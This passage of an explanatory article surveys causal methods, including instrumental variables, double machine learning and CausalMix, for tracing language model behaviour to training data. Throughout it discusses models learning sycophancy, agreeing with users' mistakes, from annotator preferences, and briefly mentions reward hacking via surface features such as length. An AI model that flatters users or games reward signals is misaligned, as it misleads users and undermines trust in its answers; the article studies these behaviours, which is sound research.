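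To study general flattery, the developer needs many runs with different shuffles. Halfway through the 10,000 pairs, a run will have used about 300 of the 600 sycophantic ones, with a standard deviation of only 12. Suppose two groups of runs differ by 12 pairs on average, so that inclusion is 2 percentage points higher in one group, and that group's models agree with mistakes 0.1 points more often. The estimated effect of the full slice, if every pair contributes equally, is

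$$\frac{0.1}{0.02} = 5 \text{ points}.$$

That looks close to the true 6 points, but the division also multiplies any error in the 0.1 by 50. If chance had made the difference 0.2 or −0.1 instead, the estimate would have been 10 or −5 points. If order had a direct effect of just 0.05 points, it would add 2.5 points to the estimate, and no number of runs would remove that error.

Statisticians call this a weak instrument. With the seed noise reported in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, detecting a difference of 0.1 points would take about 40,000 runs per group. Large seed noise isn't unusual. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026), which studied the benefits of first training models on artificial languages, found that runs differing only in their seed often showed different gains or losses.

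### Random assignment of prompts to annotators

Studies of judges suggest a more promising instrument. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, describe a 1932 study of New Jersey courts that assigned defendants to judges at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Being assigned to a severe judge is therefore an instrument for going to prison. At least 136 studies have used differences between decision-makers in this way.

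Annotators of preference data also differ. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators, which reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of annotators can change many labels, although the annotators were removed for inconsistency, which is different from having a stable taste.

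Suppose a company assigns prompts to annotators at random. One annotator prefers the reply that agrees with the user's mistake in 60% of pairs, and another in 30%. The unit is a pair, the treatment is a label that favors the agreeing reply, and the outcome is whether the trained model agrees with the mistake in that prompt. If the model agrees with the mistake in 25.5% of the first annotator's prompts and 24% of the second's, the estimated effect of the label is 1.5 / 0.3 = 5 percentage points. This is an experiment with imperfect compliance, like the flu letters, because the assigned annotator makes a label more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

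The 5 points are the effect of relabeling a pair, and they apply only to pairs on which the two annotators would disagree. The exclusion restriction is fairly plausible because the annotator only chooses between the replies. It would fail if annotators also rewrote them. The estimate again leaves out general flattery.

Measuring general flattery would require training some models on the first annotator's labels and others on the second's. Exclusion would then be much less plausible, because an annotator who likes agreement may also like confident replies, and learning to sound confident may itself make a model agree with mistakes more often. Chyn and colleagues describe the same problem with judges who decide on both pretrial detention and court-appointed lawyers. An analysis can include several treatments at once, but only under strong assumptions, such as that effects are linear and the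 same for everyone.

Directly comparing groups of annotators avoids these assumptions because it addresses a broader question. *Do LLMs Learn Hidden Preferences from Neutral Feedback* uses DPO with feedback from four cohorts on neutral data. This kind of design can show whether a cohort's labels change a model, but not which of the cohort's tastes is responsible.

Monotonicity is also doubtful. It requires the more flattering annotator to choose the agreeing reply in every pair where the stricter one would, and this fails if the stricter one is more deferential about, say, medical questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a common statistical model describes each annotator with a single number that stays the same in every context, so it can't represent such differences. Chyn and colleagues explain that the estimate still has a causal meaning if monotonicity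 holds only on average across decision-makers. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues (2024) offer joint tests of random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity, although passing such a test doesn't prove that the conditions hold.

Independence depends on how the company distributes the work. It fails if medical prompts go to annotators with medical training, unless the analysis compares annotators only within that group. Working conditions can matter too. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) shows with a simple model that if a fraction *f* of the labels come from annotators whose state changes their preferences by *δ*, the average changes by *fδ*, however many labels the company collects. If each batch of prompts goes to a single shift of workers, the batch is the unit of random assignment, and the error bars should reflect the number of batches.

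Companies often employ many annotators, so each may label few of the relevant pairs. If an annotator labels only 20, each pair's own label makes up a twentieth of that annotator's measured rate of flattery. The instrument then contains part of the treatment it is supposed to predict, along with some of the confounding. The usual remedy is to compute the rate from the annotator's other pairs. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) recommends a refined version of this estimator that avoids bias even with many decision-makers or control variables. Chyn and colleagues also advise against the common practice of discarding an instrument when a test of its strength (the first-stage F-statistic) falls below a threshold, because this selection can worsen the distortions from weak instruments.

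### Random subsampling in a data pipeline

Many datasets are too large to use in full, so a pipeline may keep a random sample of each source. If the selection doesn't change afterward, the random draw alone determines which examples are used, and the developer has a simple experiment. But later steps often remove some of the selected examples, and copies of unselected ones may enter through other sources.

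These later steps aren't random. Frauen and colleagues point out that toxicity filters may disproportionately remove text in dialect, and that removing duplicates can change how often facts appear. Comparing the examples that reached the model with those that didn't would therefore bring back confounding. The original draw is still random, so it can serve as an instrument for inclusion.

Suppose 90% of the selected preference pairs are used in training, along with 10% of the unselected pairs, which get in through duplicates. If the average margin is 0.24 nats higher for the selected pairs, the effect of training on a pair is 0.24 / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.3 nats. The comparison must include the selected pairs that the filters later removed, because dropping them would undo the randomization. This is a standard experiment with imperfect compliance, and a strong one, because dividing by 0.8 increases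 the error by only a quarter.

The exclusion assumption could fail if selection changes something besides whether a pair is included in training. For example, the pipeline might send selected pairs to an editor who improves their replies, and a pair with an improved reply might have a wider margin even if the model never trained on it. Interference between similar pairs is also a risk, as it is in comparisons at a quality threshold.

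Measuring the effect on general flattery still requires a separate draw for each run that selects either the whole slice or none of it. Drawing each pair independently would produce a weak instrument, because nearly the same share of the slice would enter every run. If the pipeline replaces the 600 pairs with other data whenever it leaves them out, the estimate measures the effect of replacing them instead of removing them.

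A developer who controls the pipeline can often choose directly which data to include, rather than rely on a random draw. Bordt and Pawelczyk did this when they reproduced the results of five earlier studies within a single pretraining run. The random draw is more useful for analyzing an existing dataset, provided that the pipeline recorded what it selected.

### Claims about instruments in alignment

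Researchers often cite Xia and colleagues' *Aligning as Debiasing* (2024) as an instrumental-variable approach to alignment, and Frauen and colleagues describe it as a framework for removing confounding. Its instrument is the reward model. The method compares the rewards for the current model's output and the initial model's output, then gives more weight in training to examples where the two rewards differ most. The training algorithm is otherwise PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method.

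The experiments measured toxicity, sentiment and bias in text from two small language models, GPT-2 and T5. On one set of prompts, the method scored 0.049 for toxicity, compared with 0.083 for ordinary PPO, with similar fluency. This is evidence that the weighting helps reduce toxicity, but not an estimate of how any training example affected the model. The method has no step that divides a change in behavior by a change in treatment.

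The reward model satisfies relevance because its scores change the language model during training, but the other conditions are much harder to defend. The scores are not random, since they depend on the prompt and on the text the language model has written. That text is also the outcome, so the score, the supposed instrument, comes after the outcome. Exclusion and monotonicity have no clear meaning without a separate treatment that the reward shifts.

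The peer reviews from ACL ARR (2024), a reviewing service for computational linguistics conferences, support this reading. The area chair, who summarized the reviews, called the method "an easy tweak to PPO". Xia and colleagues agreed that the method amounts to scaling the loss for each example, but argued that their causal model of text generation was another major contribution. The causal model may have helped them find a useful weighting, but it doesn't make the reward model an instrument in the statistical sense.

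Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes an instrument for a different problem. Reward models can learn to favor surface features such as length or bullet points, which lets a language model raise its score without giving better answers. Fokoué suggests randomly assigning templates that fix a response's format independently of its content. The proposed estimate is Cov(*Z*, *Y*) / Cov(*Z*, *D*), where *Z* is the template, *Y* is the human preference and *D* is the response, whose quality is the treatment. With two templates, this is the Wald ratio.

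Randomly assigned templates satisfy independence, but they are a poor instrument for quality. A template that changes the format but not the content has little effect on quality, so relevance fails. The format can also affect people's preferences directly, which violates exclusion. Suppose a template with bullet points raises quality by 0.01 points on some scale and ratings by 0.2 points. The estimated effect would be 20 rating points per point of quality, even though nearly all of the increase in ratings came from the bullets themselves.

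The same random templates would work well in a plain experiment, with no ratio needed, to measure how much people or a reward model favor a particular format. Fokoué does not test the instrumental proposal; the paper's simulation of reward hacking uses double machine learning. Even a valid version of the proposal would measure what people prefer in a response, not how a training example changed a model.

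No published study appears to have used an instrument to attribute a model's behavior to preference examples. Researchers who have traced a behavior to such examples have checked the result by retraining. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, for example, removing the suspected pairs reduced a harmful behavior by 63%. For general behavior, an instrument needs at least as many runs as a randomized retraining experiment and relies on more assumptions. It makes most sense for a company that already has dozens of old runs and a record of some accident that changed the data used in them.

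## Double machine learning across many training runs

Many archives contain no useful accident, so the developer has to adjust for the recorded differences between runs. The invented archive of 40 runs recorded only two features, the base model and the type of prompt. A real archive might record hundreds, such as the learning rate and the topics of the prompts, and nobody knows in advance which matter or how they combine. Machine learning is good at finding such patterns, but a model that predicts behavior well can still give a badly biased estimate of the effect of one slice of data.

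Double machine learning (DML) uses flexible prediction models to adjust for measured features, called covariates, and protects the estimated effect from most of the models' errors. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* for problems with a few treatments and many covariates.

### Regressing residuals on residuals

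Their leading example is the partially linear model:

$$Y = \theta A + g(X) + U, \qquad A = m(X) + V.$$

*Y* is the outcome, *A* is the treatment and *X* is the list of covariates. The treatment has a linear effect *θ* on the outcome, while *g*, the effect of the covariates, can have any shape. The function *m* gives the expected treatment for a run with those covariates. *U* and *V* are the unexplained parts of the outcome and the treatment, and they average zero whatever the covariates are. The method estimates *θ* using *V*, the part of the developer's decision that the covariates don't explain.

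The developer first trains one model to predict each run's agreement rate from the covariates, and another to predict whether the run used the 600 sycophantic pairs. Subtracting the predictions from the actual values leaves two residuals for each run, *Ỹ* and *Ã*. The estimated effect is the slope of a regression of one on the other:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_i \tilde A_i \tilde Y_i}{\sum_i \tilde A_i^2}.$$

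With six invented runs, the calculation looks like this:

| Run | Predicted chance of using the pairs | Used them? | *Ã* | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement | *Ỹ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | Yes | +0.3 | 26% | 29% | +3 |
| 2 | 0.7 | Yes | +0.3 | 26% | 27% | +1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | No | −0.7 | 26% | 22% | −4 |
| 4 | 0.3 | Yes | +0.7 | 15% | 19% | +4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | No | −0.3 | 15% | 14% | −1 |
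| 6 | 0.3 | No | −0.3 | 15% | 12% | −3 |

The products of the residuals add up to 8.0 and the squares of *Ã* add up to 1.34, so the estimate is 8.0/1.34, or 6.0 points. The three runs with the pairs average 25% and the three without them average 16%, a raw gap of 9 points. Runs 3 and 4 contribute 5.6 of the 8.0. They are the most informative runs because the developer did the opposite of what the covariates predicted.

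If both prediction models are ordinary linear regressions, this procedure gives the same answer as one regression on the treatment and the covariates together, as Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*. In the archive of 40 runs, it would give 7.1 points again. Unlike the single regression, DML can also use random forests, neural networks or other flexible models to make the predictions.

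Flexible models can fit the noise in their training data. In the extreme case, a model that memorized every run's agreement rate would leave residuals of zero, so the estimated effect would also be zero. DML avoids this by cross-fitting. The developer divides the runs into, say, five groups, and predicts each group with models trained on the other four. Every run contributes to the estimate, but none is used to train the models that predict it. The random division adds some noise, so it's worth repeating the analysis with different divisions.

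### Why small prediction errors do limited harm

Prediction models trained on limited data are always somewhat wrong. Suppose half of the runs use the newer base model, and the outcome predictions for those runs are 2 points too high. A simpler method might subtract the predicted background from the outcome and regress the remainder on *A* itself. Its estimate would be 1.4 points too low with the example's chances of 0.7 and 0.3, no matter how many runs the archive held.

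This error would not bias DML if the treatment predictions were correct. Among runs with the newer base model, *Ã* averages zero, so subtracting 2 points from all of their outcomes doesn't change the slope in a large sample. Bias remains only if the treatment predictions are also wrong for the same runs. If those predictions were 0.6 instead of 0.7, the estimate would be about 0.6 points too low.

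Chernozhukov and colleagues show that the main bias depends on the product of the two models' prediction errors. With 10,000 observations, errors of about a tenth in each model (on a suitable scale) have a product of about a hundredth, roughly the size of sampling noise. Each model's error can therefore shrink fairly slowly as data accumulate without making the estimate unreliable. Statisticians call this insensitivity to small prediction errors Neyman orthogonality.

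These guarantees apply to large samples, and an archive of 40 runs is very small for training two flexible models. The choice of model can matter even with far more data. Ahrens and colleagues reanalyzed how pay affects how quickly jobs are filled on the online platform MTurk, with the text of the job postings among the covariates. Different reasonable machine learning models led to different conclusions.

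### The efficient influence function

The partially linear model also assumes that the pairs have the same effect in every run. If the effect varies, the residual regression gives a weighted average, like the archive's 7.1 points, which differs from both the average over all runs and the average over runs with the pairs.

A developer who wants one of these averages in particular can start from its efficient influence function, a formula for building estimators that resist errors in the auxiliary models. For the average effect *τ* over all runs, it is

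$$\varphi_i = \mu_1(X_i) - \mu_0(X_i) + \frac{A_i\,(Y_i - \mu_1(X_i))}{e(X_i)} - \frac{(1-A_i)(Y_i - \mu_0(X_i))}{1 - e(X_i)} - \tau.$$

Here *μ*₁ and *μ*₀ are the predicted outcomes with and without the pairs, and *e* is the propensity score. The estimate is the value of *τ* that makes the average of *φ* zero. *Double/Debiased/Neyman Machine Learning of Treatment Effects* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2017) combines this kind of formula with cross-fitting.

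The first two terms are the predicted effect, and the two fractions correct it using the actual result. Suppose the outcome model predicts 19.2% for run 4 with the pairs and 13.2% without them, a predicted effect of 6 points. The run had a 0.3 chance of using the pairs, and it did use them, with an actual result of 19%. The correction is (19 − 19.2) / 0.3 = −0.7, so the run contributes 5.3 points to the average. In a large sample, the estimate is right if either the outcome model or the propensity model is right. Researchers call this property double robustness, and some have built it into methods for preference training.

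In DML, *φ* is easy to confuse with the influence functions used in attribution, because both describe what happens when one observation counts slightly more. But *φ* describes how a whole training run changes the estimated treatment effect, while attribution's influence functions describe how a training example changes the trained model. The value of *φ* for run 4 therefore gives no information about any of the 600 pairs.

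### CausalMix

Frauen and colleagues suggested using the proportions of a training mixture as the treatment, and *CausalMix* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for SFT data. It appears to be the most complete application of DML to training data so far.

It extends the method that Chen and colleagues used for Olmo 3, which *LinMix* (2026) calls regression-based data mixing. *RegMix*, another example, trained 512 models with 1 million parameters each and used the predicted best mixture to train a model with 1 billion. A formula fitted to small models this way applies only to the data the researchers started with. If a developer replaces easy mathematics problems with hard ones, the best share of mathematics may change, and the developer has to train the small models again.

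CausalMix tries to avoid this by including a description of the data pool among the inputs. Tang and colleagues trained 512 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 100,000 examples each from the public Tülu 3 dataset. In the terms of the partially linear model:

- The treatment is the logarithm of the share of each of five domains: knowledge, mathematics, coding, safety and instruction following.
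- The covariates are three statistics of the data pool. One measures how uncertain a larger model is at the hardest points of its reasoning, another how hard the text is to predict, and the third how well written it is.
- The outcome is the average score on a set of development benchmarks.

Using logarithms means that raising a domain's share from 5% to 10% has the same effect as raising it from 20% to 40%. The effects can depend on the pool, so Tang and colleagues estimate them with a causal forest, a collection of decision trees. An ordinary decision tree divides observations into groups with different outcomes, but these trees divide the runs into groups with different treatment effects. For a new pool *x*, the forest gives each run a weight *w* according to how often the trees place it in the same group as *x*, and fits the residual regression with those weights:

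$$\hat\theta(x) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i w_i(x)\,\big(\tilde Y_i - \theta \cdot \tilde A_i\big)^2.$$

*Cross-Fitting and Averaging for Machine Learning Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2020) traces such residual-based methods to work by Robinson in 1988. A forest is useful when opposite effects cancel out in the average. For example, if more knowledge data raised scores by 1 point in easy pools and lowered them by 1 point in hard ones, the average effect would be zero.

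Tang and colleagues found that the effect of adding some kinds of data depended on the type of pool. More instruction-following data improved performance in every type of pool, but more knowledge data lowered it in difficult pools. Mathematics, coding and safety data lowered performance in pools with poor writing and low reasoning complexity, and raised it in pools where writing quality and reasoning complexity were both moderate.

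The last step turns the estimated effects into a mixture. CausalMix-A gives each domain with a positive effect a share proportional to that effect, and gives the others nothing. Effects of 3 and 1 would give shares of 75% and 25%. This rule maximizes the predicted score when all the effects are positive. When one is negative, the predicted score has no maximum, because it rises without limit as that domain's share approaches zero and the logarithm of the share falls toward negative infinity. CausalMix-S instead draws 100,000 random candidate mixtures and averages the 100 with the highest predicted scores.

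### How well the mixtures performed

Tang and colleagues used the estimates from the small models to choose a mixture for a 7-billion-parameter model, trained on 800,000 examples. They compared this mixture with equal shares of each domain and with several other methods, including DMO, which chooses mixtures for SFT by modeling validation loss. They did not use the unseen benchmarks to fit the causal model.

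| Mixture | Development benchmarks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 60.02 | 49.55 |
| *RegMix* | 60.14 | 48.12 |
| DMO | 60.35 | 48.98 |
| CausalMix-A | 61.84 | 49.09 |
| CausalMix-S | 62.28 | 47.98 |

CausalMix did best on the development benchmarks, which it was optimizing, but equal shares did best on the unseen ones. On the development benchmarks, CausalMix-S beat equal shares in only two of six categories, gaining 10.8 points in coding and 7.5 in safety. It lost between 0.4 and 1.7 points in each of the other four. The safety score came from a single test, TruthfulQA.

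The results for the small models were similar. With 400,000 examples, CausalMix-A had the highest average on the development benchmarks (33.41, against 32.63 for DMO) and the lowest on the unseen ones. CausalMix-S scored almost 2 points below DMO on the development benchmarks.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the causal method. Tang and colleagues tested a version without covariates, which differs from *RegMix* mainly in predicting benchmark scores rather than validation loss. It scored 61.30 with the 7-billion-parameter model. More than half of CausalMix-S's advantage over *RegMix* may therefore come from the choice of outcome, with the covariates adding about 1 point. With the small model and 800,000 examples, the version without covariates beat CausalMix-S, 33.29 to 32.81. A version that used the covariates but skipped the residuals did worse at both sizes, and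 with the larger model it did slightly worse than equal shares. Every run used the same random seed, so nobody knows how many of these differences of a point or two would appear again with another seed.

The strongest result for the covariates comes from a different dataset of long worked solutions in mathematics and code. Tang and colleagues reused their 512 runs to choose a mixture for it without training any new small models. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on that mixture scored 66.66, compared with 63.80 for equal shares and 61.40 for *RegMix*. This is consistent with the estimated effects carrying over to new pools, but the evidence is limited because, with two domains, the method only had to choose the share of mathematics.

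The number of runs limits how much the forest can learn about different pools. Tang and colleagues had 30 statistics available for each example, but using more than three didn't improve predictions on 64 held-out runs, perhaps because the remaining runs were too few. The results also depended on the choice of auxiliary models. Their final setup scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 would mean that the estimated effects explained the residual outcomes perfectly. Using a random forest to predict the outcome, with everything else unchanged, lowered the score to −0.06.

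### Random mixtures and confounded logs

Tang and colleagues drew the 512 mixtures at random, so the data pool had no influence on which mixture a run received, and an unadjusted analysis would have estimated the average effects without bias. DML can still make estimates more precise when the covariates explain much of the outcome, as *An introduction to Causal Modelling* (2025) notes, and the causal forest can show how the effects vary.

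Tang and colleagues present CausalMix as a way to separate the effects of the mixture from confounding by the data pool. An experiment with random mixtures can't test this because it has no such confounding. In a developer's archive, people have usually chosen mixtures based on earlier results. This makes the assumptions harder to defend, and Tang and colleagues make a weaker causal claim for such cases.

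A researcher could use the 512 runs for a version of LaLonde's test. They could delete some runs so that, among the rest, difficult pools mostly came with a high share of code, then check whether DML recovered the effects found in the full set. This would be a useful but lenient test of the adjustment, because the researcher would know the confounder and have recorded it.

In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) ran a much harder test with Facebook advertisements. They used 663 experiments in which Facebook had randomly divided users into a test group, who could see the ad, and a control group, who could not. Each test group had at least a million users. Across the experiments, they measured 1,673 outcomes, such as page views and purchases. Comparing the two groups gave the true effect of the ad on the people who saw it.

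Gordon and colleagues then set the control group aside, as if the advertiser had never run an experiment. Within the test group, a median of 77% of users had seen the ad. The others had not, for example because they rarely visited Facebook or because another advertiser had outbid this one. DML had to correct for these differences using over 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, past purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond. Deep neural networks made the predictions, with three-fold cross-fitting.

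The results are expressed as lift, the percentage by which an ad raised the rate of some action among people who saw it. The last column shows the median distance between the DML estimate and the experimental result.

| Outcome | Experiment, median lift | DML, median lift | Propensity scores, median lift | DML, median error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% | 115 points |
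| Middle steps, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% | 103 points |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% | 57 points |

DML was closer to the experimental result than a simple comparison of exposed and unexposed users in roughly 80% of cases, and it removed at least half of the bias in more than half of the cases. But its estimates were still far too high on the whole, and about three quarters differed significantly from the experimental result. Gordon and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to the data rather than the models. Whether a user sees an ad depends on details of each auction that Facebook doesn't store, so even very good prediction models could not adjust for them.

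Advertising is an especially difficult case because the platform targets people who are likely to respond. A developer choosing training data may create less confounding and can ask colleagues why they made a choice, but has dozens of runs instead of millions of users. In the invented archive, even with enough runs, DML would estimate 8 points instead of 6, as matching did, unless an extra feature showed which runs had received the instruction to favor warmer replies.

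### From five domains to thousands of examples

Even with random mixtures, CausalMix estimates the effects of only five broad domains, but a developer may want to know which of 10,000 preference pairs matter. The original theory of double machine learning, by Chernozhukov and colleagues, covers a fixed, finite number of treatments, each with its own prediction model. With 512 runs and 10,000 unknown effects, infinitely many sets of effects fit the results equally well.

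Single pairs also have tiny effects. If the 600 pairs contribute equally to the 6 points, each adds 0.01 points. Suppose results vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each run has an even chance of including any given pair. With 512 runs, the standard error of each estimated effect would be at least 2 × 5 / √512 = 0.44 points, about 44 times the effect. Reducing it to 0.01 points would take a million runs.

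Semenova, Goldman and colleagues (2017), in *Orthogonal ML for Demand Estimation*, extended DML to large numbers of treatments. If the number grows slowly enough with the sample, ordinary least squares on the residuals still works. If there are more treatments than observations, they replace least squares with LASSO, which works only when few of the effects differ from zero. The number of nonzero effects must be small compared with

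$$\sqrt{\frac{N}{\log p}},$$

where *N* is the sample size and *p* the number of control variables, which in their model include the characteristics that define the treatments. With 512 runs and *p* = 10,000, this comes to about 7. The condition describes large samples and doesn't set an exact limit, but 600 sycophantic pairs are clearly far beyond it. When inclusion is random, the calculation is close to the LASSO estimate of the average marginal effect, which has the same limitation.

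Grouping works better for behaviors that come from many weak examples. Suppose the developer treats the 600 pairs as one slice and includes or omits it at random in each run. The effect to detect is then 6 points instead of 0.01, with the same standard error of about 0.44. The developer could vary twenty such slices independently across the 512 runs with little loss of precision.

Chen and colleagues reduce the number of training runs needed when a dataset changes by
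treating the unchanged domains as one group and keeping the proportions among them fixed. After revising a collection of PDF documents, they had two groups to compare and needed only eight small models.

With grouping, the developer learns only the combined effect of each group, and can miss an effect if the examples causing it are spread across many groups. If 20 contractors had each supplied 30 of the 600 pairs, grouping by contractor would split the effect into 20 parts of 0.3 points, each smaller than the standard error. Semenova and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for a similar problem with prices. They arrange products in a hierarchy, assume that most products in a branch respond alike, and use LASSO to find the exceptions. A developer could do the same with topics and subtopics of preference pairs, but would still need to suspect that agreement with mistakes was a property worth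 grouping by.

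## What causal methods learn from preference labels before training

A developer deciding whether to group data by whether replies agree with mistakes can start with the preference labels. This takes no training runs, and a dataset contains thousands of labels. Most causal research on preference data takes this approach, but it estimates how the features of a reply affect the annotator's choice, not how the resulting preference pair affects the trained model.

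| | Effect on the annotator | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One comparison of two replies | One training run |
| Treatment | A feature of a reply, such as agreeing with a mistake | Training on the 600 pairs |
| Outcome | Which reply the annotator chooses | How often the model agrees with mistakes |
| Possible answer | Annotators choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time | The pairs add 6 points |

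Frauen and colleagues apply their framework to preference learning with the prompt as the context, the two replies as the treatment and the annotator's choice as the outcome. In an attribution study, that choice is part of the treatment, because the model trains on it.

### What annotators favor

Researchers have mostly studied annotators' taste for agreement by comparing preferred replies with rejected ones. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) used logistic regression to predict annotators' choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data from 23 features of each pair of replies. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although annotators also tended to prefer truthful replies. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice. The preferred replies contained more emotional validation and indirect language than the rejected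 ones, but did not differ from them on two other measures of sycophancy.

The preference for validating replies varies a lot between datasets. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, annotators in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data preferred the more validating reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less validating one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on replies to their own prompts, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five countries. For invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

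These differences are between replies as they happened to occur, so an agreeing reply may also be warmer or more fluent. A regression can adjust only for features that someone measured. Researchers could get a cleaner estimate of the effect of agreement by showing annotators two replies that differ only in whether they agree with the user.

### When users write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out the assumptions a reward model needs to predict choices between replies that nobody has compared. They define the treatment as the prompt together with both replies. Besides consistency, they assume unconfoundedness, meaning that the texts a person sees are unrelated to that person's preferences. They also assume overlap, which they call positivity, meaning that every combination of prompt and replies has some chance of appearing.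 Under these assumptions, the observed choices identify the difference in reward between two replies, but not the reward of either one alone.

Positivity cannot hold for exact texts, since almost every possible reply is missing from any dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume that a smaller set of hidden features, such as truthfulness and length, determines the reward. Positivity then has to hold only for combinations of features, which can still be difficult. In one test, they simulated labels that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters, then trained reward models on data in which the two features were correlated to different degrees. On new pairs where the features pointed in opposite directions, accuracy fell from 64.5% with no correlation to 57.8% with a correlation of 0.9. In the full dataset, UltraFeedback, the two features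 have a correlation of 0.63.

Unconfoundedness fails when people write the prompts and then judge the replies. Medical experts, for example, may ask more specialized questions and also prefer more technical answers. The main case study of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar uses HH-RLHF, in which some labelers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, each on their own kind of prompt. Other researchers had added synthetic labels showing which reply each group would prefer on the other group's prompts. This allowed Kobalczyk and van der Schaar to vary the strength of the confounding:

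$$\rho = P(\text{type of prompt} = \text{labeler's aim}).$$

The prompt type gives no information about the labeler's aim when ρ = 0.5 and complete information when ρ = 1, as in the original data.

They trained three kinds of reward model on 30,000 pairs for each value of ρ. The base model receives the labeler's aim as an extra input. The multihead model builds a shared representation of the text, then predicts the reward for each aim with a separate component. The adversarial model adds a penalty if another network can predict the aim from the shared representation, which makes the representation less likely to store the type of prompt. The table shows accuracy on new pairs.

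| ρ | Mismatched pairs: base | Multihead | Adversarial | Matched pairs: base | Multihead | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% | 60.9% | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| 0.8 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% | 63.7% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| 0.9 | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% | 64.2% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| 1.0 | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 64.1% | 67.9% | 68.4% |

A pair is mismatched when, for instance, a labeler who cares about helpfulness judges a prompt meant to provoke harmful behavior. The adversarial model was the most accurate of the three on mismatched pairs as long as the training data contained some. At ρ = 1 it contained none, and all three models did little better than guessing on mismatched pairs. This problem would not have shown up on an ordinary test set, because accuracy on matched pairs stayed the same or improved as ρ rose.

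All three models learned from data that recorded the labeler's aim, so the experiment mainly shows what happens when overlap disappears. Unrecorded aims would be harder to handle. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking labelers to explain their choices, or generating pairs of replies that differ in one chosen feature.

The same kind of confounding could affect sycophancy. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture that models become more sycophantic when the people who write the prompts also label the replies, because a user with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that shares it. If such users chose the agreeing reply 70% of the time, while other people would choose it 50% of the time, the labels would overstate how often people in general prefer it. But this wouldn't bias a retraining experiment on the 600 pairs, because the model trains on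 the recorded labels regardless of why people chose them.

### Randomized readers and a doubly robust objective

Random assignment removes this confounding. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses data in which each reader gives a numerical response to a single text. The goal is a language model whose texts would get the highest average response from randomly chosen readers. If texts were assigned to readers at random, researchers can estimate this average for a new model by reweighting the existing responses, giving more weight to texts that the model would write more often than they appeared in the experiment. Causal preference optimization (CPO) trains a model to maximize this estimate.

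The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, adds a model *ĝ* that predicts readers' responses:

$$\hat V(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{P^f(X_i)}{P^R(X_i)}\big(Y_i - \hat g(X_i)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{X \sim P^f}\big[\hat g(X)\big].$$

*Pᶠ* is the probability that the new model writes a text, and *Pᴿ* is the probability that the experiment assigns that text to a reader. Suppose there are only two texts, which the experiment shows equally often, and readers rate them 70 and 40 on average. A model that writes the first text 80% of the time has a true value of 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64. If *ĝ* wrongly predicts ratings of 30 and 60, its predictions alone give 36. The correction term adds 0.8 × (70 − 30) + 0.2 × (40 − 60) = 28, which raises the estimate to 64. The estimate is unbiased if either *Pᴿ* or *ĝ* is correct, and in a randomized experiment the researchers know *Pᴿ*.

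Lin and colleagues tested this on a randomized experiment in which people read short texts about the 2019–2020 protests in Hong Kong and rated, from 0 to 100, how much the United States should support the protesters. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to write persuasive texts, and GPT-4 chose the more convincing of two models' outputs. CPO won 54.2% of comparisons against a method that relied only on predicted responses, and 55.9% against DR-CPO. The ratings were hard to predict, so the model that predicted responses may have added more noise than information. On a second dataset, where the goal was less hateful text, DR-CPO won 56.0% of comparisons against the prediction-only method.

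To imitate severe confounding, they reversed the sign of every rating used to train the response model, so that a rating of 60 became −60. DR-CPO still used the correct ratings in its correction term. They then compared models trained with the correct and reversed response models:

| Method | Win rate of the version with correct ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted responses only | 54.6% | 50.6% to 58.6% |
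| CPO (no response model) | 50.5% | 46.5% to 54.5% |
| DR-CPO | 45.6% | 41.6% to 49.6% |

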